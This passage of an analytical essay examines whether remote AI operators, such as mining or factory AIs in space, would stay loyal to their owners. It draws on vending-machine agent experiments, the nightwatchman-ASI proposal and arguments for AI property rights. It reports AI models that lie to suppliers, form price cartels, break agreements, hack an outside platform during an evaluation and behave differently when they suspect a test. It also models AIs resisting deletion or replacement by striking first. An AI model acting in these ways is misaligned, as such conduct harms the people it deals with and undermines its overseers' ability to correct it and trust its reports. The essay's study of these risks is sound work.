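Luna also has less operational control than the phrase "AI-run shop" suggests. Andon Labs legally employs the staff (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). One clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that keeps a checklist. He sometimes ignores its instructions, and it repeatedly asks him to pick up an electrical cover fixed to the floor, which it mistakes for a loose coaster. In August, Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of the attendance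 policy it had written (Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). People at Andon Labs then reviewed the decision and carried it out, and Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, notes that such agents have trouble acting unless someone prompts them.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

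### Mistakes, favours and lies

A falling bank balance does not show whether the operator was incompetent or disloyal. An incompetent operator tries to do what the owner wants and fails, while a disloyal one knows what the owner wants but does something else for reasons of its own. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation with several vending sites, is based on a similar criticism, that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

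The AI agent Mona made mistakes in its first week at a Stockholm café that any owner would put down to incompetence rather than a plot. It ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff thought they would explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches (Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*).

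Claudius's discounts are harder to classify because they moved the owner's money to other people. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that the company's other vending agents also regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit. An East India Company merchant who gave away stock like this would have been suspected of taking a share, but Claudius kept nothing. It seems to have treated whoever was talking to it as the person it worked for, which is an innocent failure of loyalty.

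Newer models negotiate more aggressively, and some lie. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a price cartel in a simulation with several competing vending machines, raised the price of bottled water to $3, and steered rivals towards expensive suppliers. Claude Fable 5 invented a cheaper competing quote to pressure a supplier, and in other simulations it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs (Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*). In July, Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its competitors, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents could email one another under pseudonyms, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the first to propose a minimum price, which it then undercut.

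All three models that Andon Labs tested in September deceived suppliers, though they did not collude. Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of not reporting duplicate shipments.

All this cheating made money for the account the agents had been told to grow. The victims were suppliers and rivals, so strictly speaking the agents were loyal to the owner. The owner of a distant factory still has reason to worry, because the operator writes the production log, and an agent that can fake a price history for a supplier can also fake an output figure for its owner. Vending-Bench doesn't test whether an agent would do so, since Andon Labs reads the score directly from the bank balance and doesn't rely on the agent's own report of its sales.

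Good conduct and good results don't reliably go together. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better than its predecessors but earned less. An owner who chose an operator by its simulated earnings in July would have chosen Opus 5, even though it broke agreements.

An agent can also go beyond its orders in a way that harms its owner. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, an outside company's platform for sharing AI models.

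The agents were being tested on hacking, so their readiness to hack is not surprising, but nobody wanted them to hack Hugging Face. An AI operator on an asteroid, told to raise output, might overstep in a similar way, for example by taking ore from a neighbouring mine.

### Do agency losses have a limit?

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson argues that decades of economic research on unfaithful agents should ease fears about AI. He was replying to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had described a future in which AI systems pursue easily measured targets, such as reported profits or low complaint figures, and gradually gain so much influence that people can no longer correct them.

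Hanson treats this as an agency problem. He accepts that more capable agents may take more for themselves, but he expects the loss to grow roughly in proportion to output. If an operator that earns 100 costs its owner 17, one that earns 1,000 might cost 170, and the owner would still be far better off with the second. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are as clever as possible, yet the losses in those models stay modest. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, where it is far from obvious that the child does worse with cleverer ones. He puts the burden of argument on anyone who thinks AI is radically different.

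Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson searched the economic literature and consulted specialists in contract theory, and found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. In the usual model, both sides are perfectly rational and the principal knows every action open to the agent, so the model leaves out the main worry, that the agent will do something the principal never thought of. Most models also assume a court that enforces whatever the parties sign. Their results depend so heavily on details that a modest loss in one setting is little evidence that the loss would be modest in another. Hanson replied that people could dismiss any theory in this way.

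Carlier and Davidson seem to have the stronger argument about space, partly because a point they concede may not hold there. They expect that people who could not enforce agreements with AI systems would notice and stop using the systems. That is reasonable for a shop in San Francisco, since Andon Labs can shut Luna down at any time. But the owner of an asteroid factory may discover the problem only after launch, when it can no longer shut the AI down.

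Hanson lists conditions that make agency problems harder, including hidden actions, noisy information about results, and agents that can easily coordinate. The list fits a distant factory fairly well. He did not say that losses stay modest when all three conditions occur together.

Small losses can also add up. Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that his scenario needs only ordinary agency losses, because the danger lies in what AI systems later do with their gains. Suppose an AI operator diverts ore worth 6 a year from a factory that earns 100 a year. An owner might well tolerate that. A human clerk who skimmed 6% would probably spend it, but if the operator puts the ore into machinery that doubles in value every two years, after ten years it will have machinery worth about 450, or four and a half years of the factory's earnings.

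A comment on Overcoming Bias points to an early experiment that bears on whether present systems have this kind of conflict with their principals. Phelps and Ranson (2023) gave two older OpenAI models a simple online shopping task, and both overrode the objectives of the person they were shopping for.

### Where agency law runs out

Lawyers have their own rules for people who act on behalf of others. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines them with the economics and asks how well either works for software. Kolt's opening example is a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are acceptable, how often the agent must report, and whether it may hand work to other agents. (Luna began with the same $100,000 and has gone in the other direction.)

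The common law of agency has answers to such questions for human agents, such as the duties to stay within their authority and to be loyal. But it assumes that the agent has agreed to act under the principal's control, and it's unclear what agreement would mean for a program.

Kolt doubts that the three usual remedies (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) will work well on AI agents, because nobody can fully interpret their decisions and they act so fast and on such a scale. Each of these problems gets worse with distance. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing time could replace wages as an incentive, but an AI operator that builds its own computers could supply its own. Human monitoring is slow even in an office, and light-lag makes it slower. Courts can enforce rules against the company and the developer, but not against the AI itself.

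Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal arrangements that make agents' activity visible and make someone liable for it.

### AI operators and company servants

The chartered companies largely had to take people as they were. An owner of AI systems can choose more freely what it sends, but has less control over it afterwards.

| | Servant of a chartered company | AI operator |
|---|---|---|
| Before departure | References, an oath and a bond | Training, repeated tests and partial inspection of its workings |
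| Pay | Salary, private trade or both | Needs none, so the owner cannot threaten to stop it |
| Replacement | Another man, after months at sea | A fresh copy by radio, if the site accepts it |
| Faults | Differed from man to man | The same in every copy |
| Ties to home | Family, estates, reputation, hope of return | None, unless training provides a substitute |
| Length of service | Often cut short by death or retirement | Possibly decades |

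Training is the largest advantage. A developer can try to shape the operator's aims, whereas the directors in London could only give a clerk reasons to behave. The owner needs no sanctions if training works, but if it only partly works, the owner may not find out which aims it failed to shape.

Using copies of the same AI to run every site makes it more likely that the owner will lose them all at once. If each of twenty operators has a 2% chance of defecting, the owner should expect to lose 0.4 sites on average, whether the operators are independent or identical. But the chance of losing all twenty is about 1 in 10^34 if the operators are independent, and 2% if they are identical and react identically. An owner could spread the risk by buying operators from several developers, but those operators may still share faults. The models that Andon Labs tested in September came from three developers,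 and all of them deceived suppliers.

Copies of an AI model may also be poor at informing on each other. Arent Barentsz wrote to the Dutch directors partly because he had quarrelled with officials in Batavia, but the AI agents Claudius and Seymour Cash had no serious quarrels.

### What short tests can't settle

If a developer runs an operator through 1,000 simulated years and it never diverts anything, the operator could still have a 0.3% chance of defecting each year. At that rate, about one in twenty such tests would show no defections. A company that runs 50 sites for 20 years also accumulates 1,000 years of operation, so it should expect about three defections at the same rate.

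Even this overrates the test, because it assumes that the operator behaves in a simulated year as it would in a real one. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected that it was sitting an exam and recalled details from the published paper about the test, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. It placed such small orders that it missed the wholesale discounts, and it came 12th. Some of its suspicions were correct, since the simulation does include dishonest suppliers.

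When a model treats a scenario as a likely test, its score measures how it behaves in tests. It might be more careful in them than it would be on an asteroid, or it might mistake a real furnace alarm there for another test. The score doesn't show whether it would do either.

Success on many short tests doesn't show that an agent will stay reliable for years. The first Vending-Bench agents handled individual tasks well enough but went wrong over time. Newer models have improved on this, but no one has watched one run a site for ten years. By then, an AI operating a mine would have replaced much of its own hardware, been updated many times and perhaps gone months without hearing from its owner.

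None of the agents running shops has faced a serious temptation. In the loyalty condition, G was close to zero in every shop because a language model has little use for the soft drinks in its fridge.

An owner could get far better evidence than a vending machine can give by first letting the operator work alone on the Moon for a day, then a month, then a year, with a person ready to take over. The operator would still know, though, that people could reach it in about three days on the Moon but not on an asteroid.

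## Proposals to send an enforcing AI with every interstellar probe

If an operator went wrong at another star, nobody could get there in time to take over. Suppose a company on Earth holds title to a mine 100 light-years away, and the operator starts keeping everything the mine produces. The news takes 100 years to reach Earth, and a ship travelling at half the speed of light, far faster than any yet built, takes another 200 to get there. With the earlier values for the loyalty condition, V = 100 and p = 0.8, an operator with a yearly discount factor of 0.99 would value a penalty 300 years away at about 4, so a gain of 50 would easily outweigh it.

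With a discount factor of 0.999, the same penalty counts as about 59, which is enough to deter the operator. But p would be unlikely to stay at 0.8, because the operator would have three centuries to build defences and the company might not exist by the end of them. The company couldn't withhold spare parts either, because an interstellar mission would have to be self-sufficient (Haqq-Misra 2023, *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*).

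*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, adds that it is unclear who would punish an aggressor, because each neighbour would rather strengthen its own defences and leave the punishment to others. The essay also cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months. Three months is not a sharp limit, since the East India Company's letters took at least twice as long and its directors still kept some control. But a message from even the nearest star would take more than four years, about 17 times the three-month delay.

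Forethought concludes that enforcement between stars must be local and must prevent breaches, since nobody can punish them afterwards. It therefore proposes that every probe carry an enforcing AI, which it calls a nightwatchman.

### Title to galaxies

The proposal grew out of a sentence about property. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) recommends how governments should handle AI. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) until 2040, and people then begin to divide up the stars. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the team moved this material from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because auctions of galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington.

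Under the epilogue's scheme, people receive permanent claims to space resources and can sell them. Someone who never leaves Earth could therefore hold title to a galaxy. To protect such claims, the supplement suggests that every probe sent to settle another star carry "a nightwatchman ASI" (artificial superintelligence). This ASI would stop the colony from sending out probes to seize what belongs to others.

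Forethought developed this suggestion into a proposal and credits earlier versions of the idea, including a long forum comment by Avi Parrack. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "night-watchman state", which protects people's rights and does little else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a similar system for Earth, as the central part of a treaty between the United States and China.

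Reliable enforcement would make the initial distribution of claims matter more, because it would protect even an unfair one. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that rich people would buy up poor people's claims and keep them for ever. It compares the scheme to Russia's post-Soviet privatisation, when ordinary people sold their vouchers cheaply and a few buyers gained control within a decade. The essay proposes banning all sales.

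The supplement's own ideas include a waiting period before anyone can sell, and distributing resources in stages: 10% now, 10% in a century and 10% in a millennium. Stages seem the more useful precaution, because if the first round were a mistake, the other 90% could still be distributed differently.

### From launch to the next colony

Forethought wants the nightwatchman to prevent harms that one colony could impose on all the others. A colony might waste whole stars in a race to claim more of them, or create enormous suffering. It might also trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle it reached. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, estimates a roughly 25% chance that anyone could ever trigger it deliberately.

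Rare failures become likely when there are enough colonies. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, a galaxy with 100 billion settled stars would have about 100,000 failures.

Governments might have to delay launching probes until they had agreed on the nightwatchman's design and instructions. Slow probes that can't copy themselves could launch without one, but a nightwatchman sent after a fast probe might arrive too late. If a probe left at half the speed of light and a nightwatchman followed ten years later at 60% of the speed of light, the nightwatchman would catch up only after 30 light-years. The probe would reach any closer star first and could start building there.

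In the colony, the nightwatchman would keep a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning it could defeat anything the inhabitants used against it. It would monitor industrial growth and the creation of new superintelligent systems, and make sure that each new system either shared its aims or could not interfere with it. If the nightwatchman started with ten times the colony's strength and the colony doubled its industry every year, the advantage would last 3.3 years unless the nightwatchman expanded too or held the colony back. It would probably end up running a large share of the industry itself.

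Every probe leaving the colony would have to carry a copy of the nightwatchman, and each new colony would apply the same rule to its own probes. A colony that escaped the rule might outgrow the rest, as the faulty lunar factories would.

To catch prohibited activities, the nightwatchman or a delegate would audit how the colony used its computers and other resources. It might also collect taxes for public goods such as defence against aliens. The inhabitants would govern themselves in everything else.

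The nightwatchman could also enforce contracts. Forethought imagines a bargain between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl devotes some of his resources to something Andy values, and in return Andy runs computer copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl keeps his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out. A nightwatchman at each end would check locally that each party was complying.

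An owner on Earth could use the same service. She might let an operator mine her star system on condition that it spends a tenth of its computing time on work she has chosen, and the enforcing AI could check this every day. She would have to ask for something that can be sent by radio, or that she values even if she never receives it, because goods such as steel beams would hardly be worth shipping from another star.

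Finally, the nightwatchman would accept new rules from "legitimate authorities", for example if everyone voted for a new prohibition or a scientist discovered another way to destroy the universe. If the furthest colony is 100 light-years from Earth, a vote would take at least 300 years, because the proposal, the returning votes and the result would each take 100 years to travel. As the universe expands, the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages. A fast update channel would also be dangerous, because anyone who could forge an update could change the rules in every colony it reached.

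### Storing a goal for a billion years

Forethought asks for "100% reliability", which it defines in a footnote as an expected number of failures far below one across all colonies and the whole future. With 100 billion colonies, each nightwatchman would need a lifetime chance of failure far below 1 in 100 billion. Testing alone could not establish this, because engineers would need about 300 billion realistic trials without a failure even to be 95% confident that the chance is below 1 in 100 billion. The assurance would have to come from the design, and Forethought suggests backups, error correction and software mathematically proven to meet its specification.

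*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the fullest technical argument for such a design. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They argue that it would be feasible for institutions run by such systems to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, but they leave largely open whether anyone will create such institutions.

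A written law can't cover every case, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore store a goal as a complete AI system. Before being stored, the system would spend a long time discussing borderline cases with the institution's founders. When a hard case came up later, the institution would start a fresh copy and ask it for a judgment.

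The stored copy must not decay. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose there are three copies of each bit, and each copy has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), or if all three are, which has probability p³. Together these give

3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.001, this is about 3 in a million. More copies lower the chance quickly:

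| Copies | Chance that the majority is wrong, for p = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | About 3 in a million |
| 5 | About 1 in 100 million |
| 7 | About 3.5 in 100 billion |

Three copies would still be too few for a nightwatchman. If it compared and repaired them once a year, with p as the yearly chance of damage, a given bit would probably go wrong within a million years. With 21 copies, a stored mind of 10^15 bits would have about a 1 in 3,000 chance of a single wrong bit in a billion years. Modern error-correcting codes give the same protection with much less extra storage.

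Calculations can go wrong too. The remedy is to split a calculation into parts, run each part on several machines and pass on the most common result. The extra hardware needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

This assumes that errors are independent, but a meteorite that hits a computer damages every copy inside it. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose keeping copies in many distant places and replacing any that an accident destroys. Colonies too far apart to communicate could each stay true to the original. If they met again, they could settle any differences using a procedure they had all carried from the start.

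### What copying can't correct

Majority voting protects against random damage because each copy is damaged independently, but a design flaw affects every copy. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the nightwatchman's designers made a mistake that causes it to misread a certain kind of emergency. If they did, all the copies will agree on the wrong answer. The chance of failure in that emergency is therefore slightly over 1% with three copies and still 1% with 21.

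Error correction would also preserve a mistaken goal. *AI 2040* has rules against slavery and torture, but according to a passage of its supplement quoted by readers on the Alignment Forum, advanced AI might have to work out "the precise bounds" of such a rule. If the designers' definition of suffering left out some kind of digital mind, the nightwatchman could allow such a mind to be tortured for a billion years, even with no errors in its stored data.

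A nightwatchman's goals can also change without any hardware error, because it has to learn about its colony and learning changes an AI system. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that digital error correction does not prevent unwelcome changes that come from processing data correctly. Its main remedy is to start up the original system from time to time and have it check its more experienced successors. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, which summarises a related paper, compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

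The original would need a briefing on what had happened since it went into storage, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence its verdict. Finnveden and colleagues propose giving several copies the evidence in different orders and letting them compare conclusions. If the copies still disagreed, a very cautious institution could avoid the question, or even halt philosophical and technological progress so that such questions stopped arising.

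That last resort would work badly for a nightwatchman. If it stopped learning while its colony kept inventing things, it would lose its decisive advantage, so it would also have to stop the colony's progress. *AGI and Lock-in* mostly considers AI at about human level, whereas a nightwatchman would have to supervise superintelligent systems or forbid them. The paper warns that a loyal system may struggle to supervise a much more capable one.

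### Control passes to the nightwatchman

A nightwatchman changes the loyalty condition for the colony's operator by cutting the response delay from centuries to perhaps a few hours and raising the chance of detection, p, to nearly 1. With p = 0.99, a penalty of 100 counts as about 99, which outweighs a gain of 50.

The nightwatchman faces no such penalty. It could take the whole star system, and by design nothing there could stop it. Anyone who tried to punish it from Earth would face the same 300-year delay and a stronger opponent. V is zero unless its makers have given it something to lose, so the security of the owner's title depends entirely on the nightwatchman's design.

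A nightwatchman AI could still be an improvement, because engineers could concentrate on a single system whose job doesn't change, instead of the owner having to trust every operator and every later generation of settlers. But the job is broader than the name suggests. The AI would have to recognise unknown superweapons, judge whether a computer was producing suffering, and interpret contracts between people two million light-years apart.

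Forethought raises several objections to its own proposal, including lock-in, where an early choice becomes almost impossible to change. A code that covered too much could prevent moral progress, while one that covered too little, or was too easy to change, would let bad actors get around it. Forethought replies that the alternatives, such as letting a wise AI make every important decision in each star system, would lock in more.

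A fault shared by every nightwatchman would endanger every colony at once. Forethought considers using different designs, but the more designs there are, the more likely it is that at least one has a flaw. If each design had an independent 1% chance of a serious flaw, using a single design would carry a 1% chance of losing all the colonies. With ten designs, each guarding a tenth of the colonies, the chance of losing all of them would be negligible, but the chance of losing at least a tenth would be 9.6%. A single design is therefore safer if one rogue colony could destroy the universe, but ten are better if the damage would stay local.

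Engineers could also put three different designs in each colony and let the majority decide. If each design had a 1% chance of a flaw, the formula above would give about a 0.03% chance that the majority is flawed. But two designs would have to be strong enough to overpower the third, and designers tend to make the same mistakes. In September, Andon Labs tested models from three developers, and all the models deceived suppliers.

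Even if nothing goes wrong, the nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial site in a star system, which some people would regard as incompatible with freedom or privacy. Forethought would limit enforcement to the gravest harms and accept laxer checks for offences such as tax evasion. Nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had carried galaxies too far apart to affect each other. *AGI and Lock-in* cites a prediction that this will happen in about 150 billion years. But suffering could still occur inside a galaxy after that, and the nightwatchmen's makers would be relying on them to give up power.

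Forethought's support depends on strong guarantees that a nightwatchman would enforce only the narrow code. Without them, it says it "would probably oppose" the proposal. It expects that people will eventually be able to build provably secure AI systems with precisely specified tasks. The condition seems right, but it is hard to meet because a proof shows only that software matches its specification, and somebody still has to write down what counts as a superweapon or as suffering.

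A commenter on *A nightwatchman on every probe* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested gathering more experience first. People would receive ten times more resources at each step and see what went wrong. It would take about seven steps for them to reach their share of the Sun's output. This would expose some faults while other people were still close enough to intervene, but it would not show how a nightwatchman behaves when nobody is close enough to do so.

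### Would states agree to it?

Haqq-Misra proposes judging systems of interstellar government by whether they fit the Outer Space Treaty, fit the record of international cooperation, and stay within the hard limits of technology, politics and resources. A system need not meet all three criteria, because they are meant for comparing proposals. Haqq-Misra published them three years before Forethought's essay, but they apply well enough to nightwatchmen.

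| Part of the test | In the nightwatchman's favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty | It could provide the "continuing supervision" that states owe under Article VI | States can't grant title to stars under Article II, and Article IV bans military installations and weapons tests on other worlds |
| Historical record | States can make voluntary agreements | Major space powers tend to resist new authorities and new treaties |
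| Hard limits | Local decisions avoid the communication delay, and error correction may keep the system running | Nobody has built such a system, and there must be a plausible political path from the present |

The historical part is the most damaging. Haqq-Misra expects that major space powers will oppose any new organisation with authority over them, and that too few of them will join new space treaties for the treaties to matter. The United States stayed out of the Law of the Sea Convention partly because it created an authority over the seabed. No state able to launch spacecraft joined the Moon Agreement of 1979, which called for an international regime to share out lunar resources. A nightwatchman would have far more power than the seabed authority or the lunar regime. Haqq-Misra presents these expectations as a working hypothesis, and a deal between the United States and China like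 the one in *AI 2040* would refute it.

Even that deal might not be enough. Most treaties can still work if a few countries stay out, but a single fast, self-copying probe without a nightwatchman could start a line of colonies that no nightwatchman controls. Haqq-Misra mentions the remote possibility that a company would launch from a country that has not ratified the Outer Space Treaty. In 2023, 22 countries had signed that treaty but not ratified it.

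## Whether AI operators would honour human title if they could own property too

A nightwatchman would protect human title by compulsion. Some writers would rather give AI systems a reason to respect it by letting them own property too. An operator with savings, contracts and a claim on next year's profits would have something to lose, so V in the loyalty condition would no longer be zero.

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes that the law should let AI systems capable of pursuing long-term goals make contracts, hold property and sue anyone who harms them, as corporations can. The aim is human safety, and the argument does not depend on whether such systems are conscious.

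### Why both sides would strike first

Under present law an AI system belongs to its maker, who may delete or retrain it at will. Companies will often want to, because a system whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. If the first system can foresee its replacement, it has a reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this conflict as a game between humans and AI systems, in which each side can either attack the other, which means permanently disabling it, or ignore it.

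| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

The AI and the humans face what economists call a prisoner's dilemma. If the humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking rather than 0, and if they don't, it gets 5,000 rather than 3,000. The same is true for the humans, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each.

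The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. The order depends on the assumptions that the winner takes over the loser's resources, that fighting destroys some of them, and that striking first gives an advantage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would make peace easier. The assumption about striking first fits a distant factory quite well. The company might attack by sending a signal that erases the operator's software, and the operator might attack by changing the codes before that signal arrives.

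Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion. A law against deletion might help a little. Suppose that under such a law an AI that submits and works for humans gets 1,500, while the humans get 3,500. The AI now prefers submitting to fighting, and the humans prefer its labour to leaving it alone. But if a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the arrangement would fail. The humans would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI from fighting, which would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise of better treatment, since every improvement would leave humans with less.

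### Many small trades

Humans and AIs can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because the winner of such a war would leave no court to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein hope to rely instead on ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes. Whoever performs first risks getting nothing back unless a court can enforce the deal. When a court can, each side gets a payoff of 3 from an honest trade and only 2 from a broken one, so both perform.

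A gain of 3 per trade is small compared with 5,000, but the two sides can keep trading, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001.

That sum leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that including it would generally just mean more rounds, but more rounds may not be enough. With a yearly discount factor of 0.95, a payment of 3 every year for ever is worth 3/(1 − 0.95), or 60, today, so extra years can never raise the total to 5,000. Trade would have to bring the AI 250 a year, or 5% of what it could seize. At a discount factor of 0.99, it would have to bring 50 a year. The size of the yearly gain from trade, relative to what the AI could seize, therefore matters more than the number of trades.

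A mine would have trouble meeting two other conditions. The trade must have no known last round, because each side would have reason to attack just before it, and a mine's last round comes when the ore runs out, though the company could promise the operator another asteroid. Each side must also expect the other to keep trading. Mutual attack is an equilibrium even when both sides would gain more from trade, because neither side wants to be trading when the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein therefore want governments to grant the rights early, while AI systems are still too weak to threaten anyone, to signal that humans intend to trade.

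There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious conflict today, and in one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in both cases lived close together and could all hurt one another.

The right to make contracts depends on the other two rights. Without property rights, anyone could confiscate what the AI had earned, and if it couldn't sue over deliberate harm, people could threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein would withhold some other rights for safety, including privacy, self-improvement and reproduction. A ban on unsupervised reproduction would be hard to reconcile with a self-replicating factory, because each new factory needs an AI operator.

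### What Earth could sell to a factory

Trade restrains the operator only if Earth has something the operator wants. Salib and Goldstein argue that humans could keep selling their labour even to AI systems that do every job better, because of comparative advantage. Their example is Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. Doing her own tax return would take half an hour and cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays Betty $300 to do it, even though Betty takes twice as long. An AI short of chips might likewise pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work. The argument no longer holds if the AI is short of something that people also need to stay alive, such as energy.

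The argument is weaker on an asteroid, because workers have to get there. Feeding and housing a mechanic in the asteroid belt would probably cost more than the chips the operator saved by hiring her. People on Earth could sell goods instead, but the factory will need fewer of them as it makes more of its own parts. Computing time on Earth might remain a useful export longest, because the results can travel by radio in well under an hour.

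Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme fails for an AI so powerful that it has nothing to fear from humans and nothing to gain from them. Distance can put a much weaker AI in the same position. A mediocre operator has little to fear or gain from humans if it makes its own chips and the nearest ship is four years away.

### How large a share the operator would need

Profit sharing is the simplest form of trade with an operator. Suppose a factory makes beams worth 100 a year, and the company offers the operator a share s of their value, paid in chips and computing time. If the operator keeps everything, it gains the company's part, 1 − s. The company can respond by cutting it off. Without Earth, the operator could still get a fraction q of the factory's full value, since some machines would fail and nobody would buy the beams. Being cut off therefore costs it 1 − q. With both quantities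 measured as fractions of a year's output, the loyalty condition becomes

1 − s ≤ p × d^T × (1 − q).

The right-hand side is the most the company can keep. Suppose p = 0.8 and d = 0.95, as before, and the operator could get only 20% of the factory's value without Earth. If the cut-off takes effect after a year, the right-hand side is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.8, or about 0.61. The company can then keep at most about 61 a year, and the operator needs at least 39.

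| Value the operator could get without Earth, q | Years until the cut-off bites, T | Smallest share that keeps it loyal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 39% |
| 20% | 10 | 62% |
| 50% | 3 | 66% |
| 90% | 3 | 93% |
| 100% | Any | 100% |

A share fixed at launch would therefore become too small as the factory became able to make more of its own parts. The company would have to keep raising the share. At full closure, when the factory needed no outside parts, the company would have to offer the whole, which would amount to giving the factory away.

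The company might do better if it could threaten to send a ship. Salib and Goldstein describe a war that destroys 20% of the resources at stake and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than that. Suppose the factory is worth 100 and the company would also have to spend 30 on the ship. The company's expected gain from fighting falls to 10, while the operator's is still 40. The operator could then demand nearly 90, and the company would still do better by agreeing than by fighting.

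A share also gives the operator a reason to under-report. If it is entitled to 40% and makes 100, it should get 40. If it reports only 80, it gets 32 plus the 20 it hid, for a total of 52. A fixed delivery of 60 a year would remove this incentive, because the company would no longer need to know how much the operator kept, just as the East India Company didn't need to know how much was made from the private trade it permitted.

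The operator would also have to trust the company to pay. At present a company could promise its AI system a 39% share and cancel the promise the next day, and no court would hear the system's complaint. Rights to contract and sue would fix that, because the company is on Earth, within reach of the courts. Those rights would protect the company less, since a court could order the operator to hand over beams but could not send anyone to collect them. The company could address this by paying part of the operator's share into an account on Earth, which a court could freeze if deliveries stopped. The Hudson's Bay Company withheld wages for the same purpose, but the method works only if the operator cares about its savings.

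### The fear of being next

Assadi's argument in *The case for AI property rights* does not depend on trade between humans and AI systems. He supposes that human labour has become worthless and that people live off their investments, and he still expects AI systems to leave those investments alone. Assadi works for Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers.

His analogy is Alaska, where property outside federal hands is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the money, and they would win any war over it. They don't, he argues, mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next and would stop investing. He points to Soviet Russia, which nationalised industry without compensation between 1918 and 1921 and saw its economy collapse. (A civil war was going on at the time, so expropriation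 can't take all the blame.)

AI systems that owned property would also have a reason to honour human title. Today's best system will be obsolete one day, and if it has helped to take property from people who no longer produce anything, it has set a precedent for taking its own. Even a system that could never become obsolete might leave human property alone, because the weaker systems it employs could stop working if they expected to lose theirs.

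In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan asked what would happen if each of many AI systems had, say, a 0.5% chance of starting to expropriate people. With a hundred independent systems, the chance that at least one starts is about 39%, and once one breaks the norm, the others have less reason to keep it. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but thought that AI systems might police one another to protect their own property. He put the risk of outcomes such as human extinction at 5 to 10% if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These figures are guesses, and 5 to 10% is a high risk even if the scheme works.

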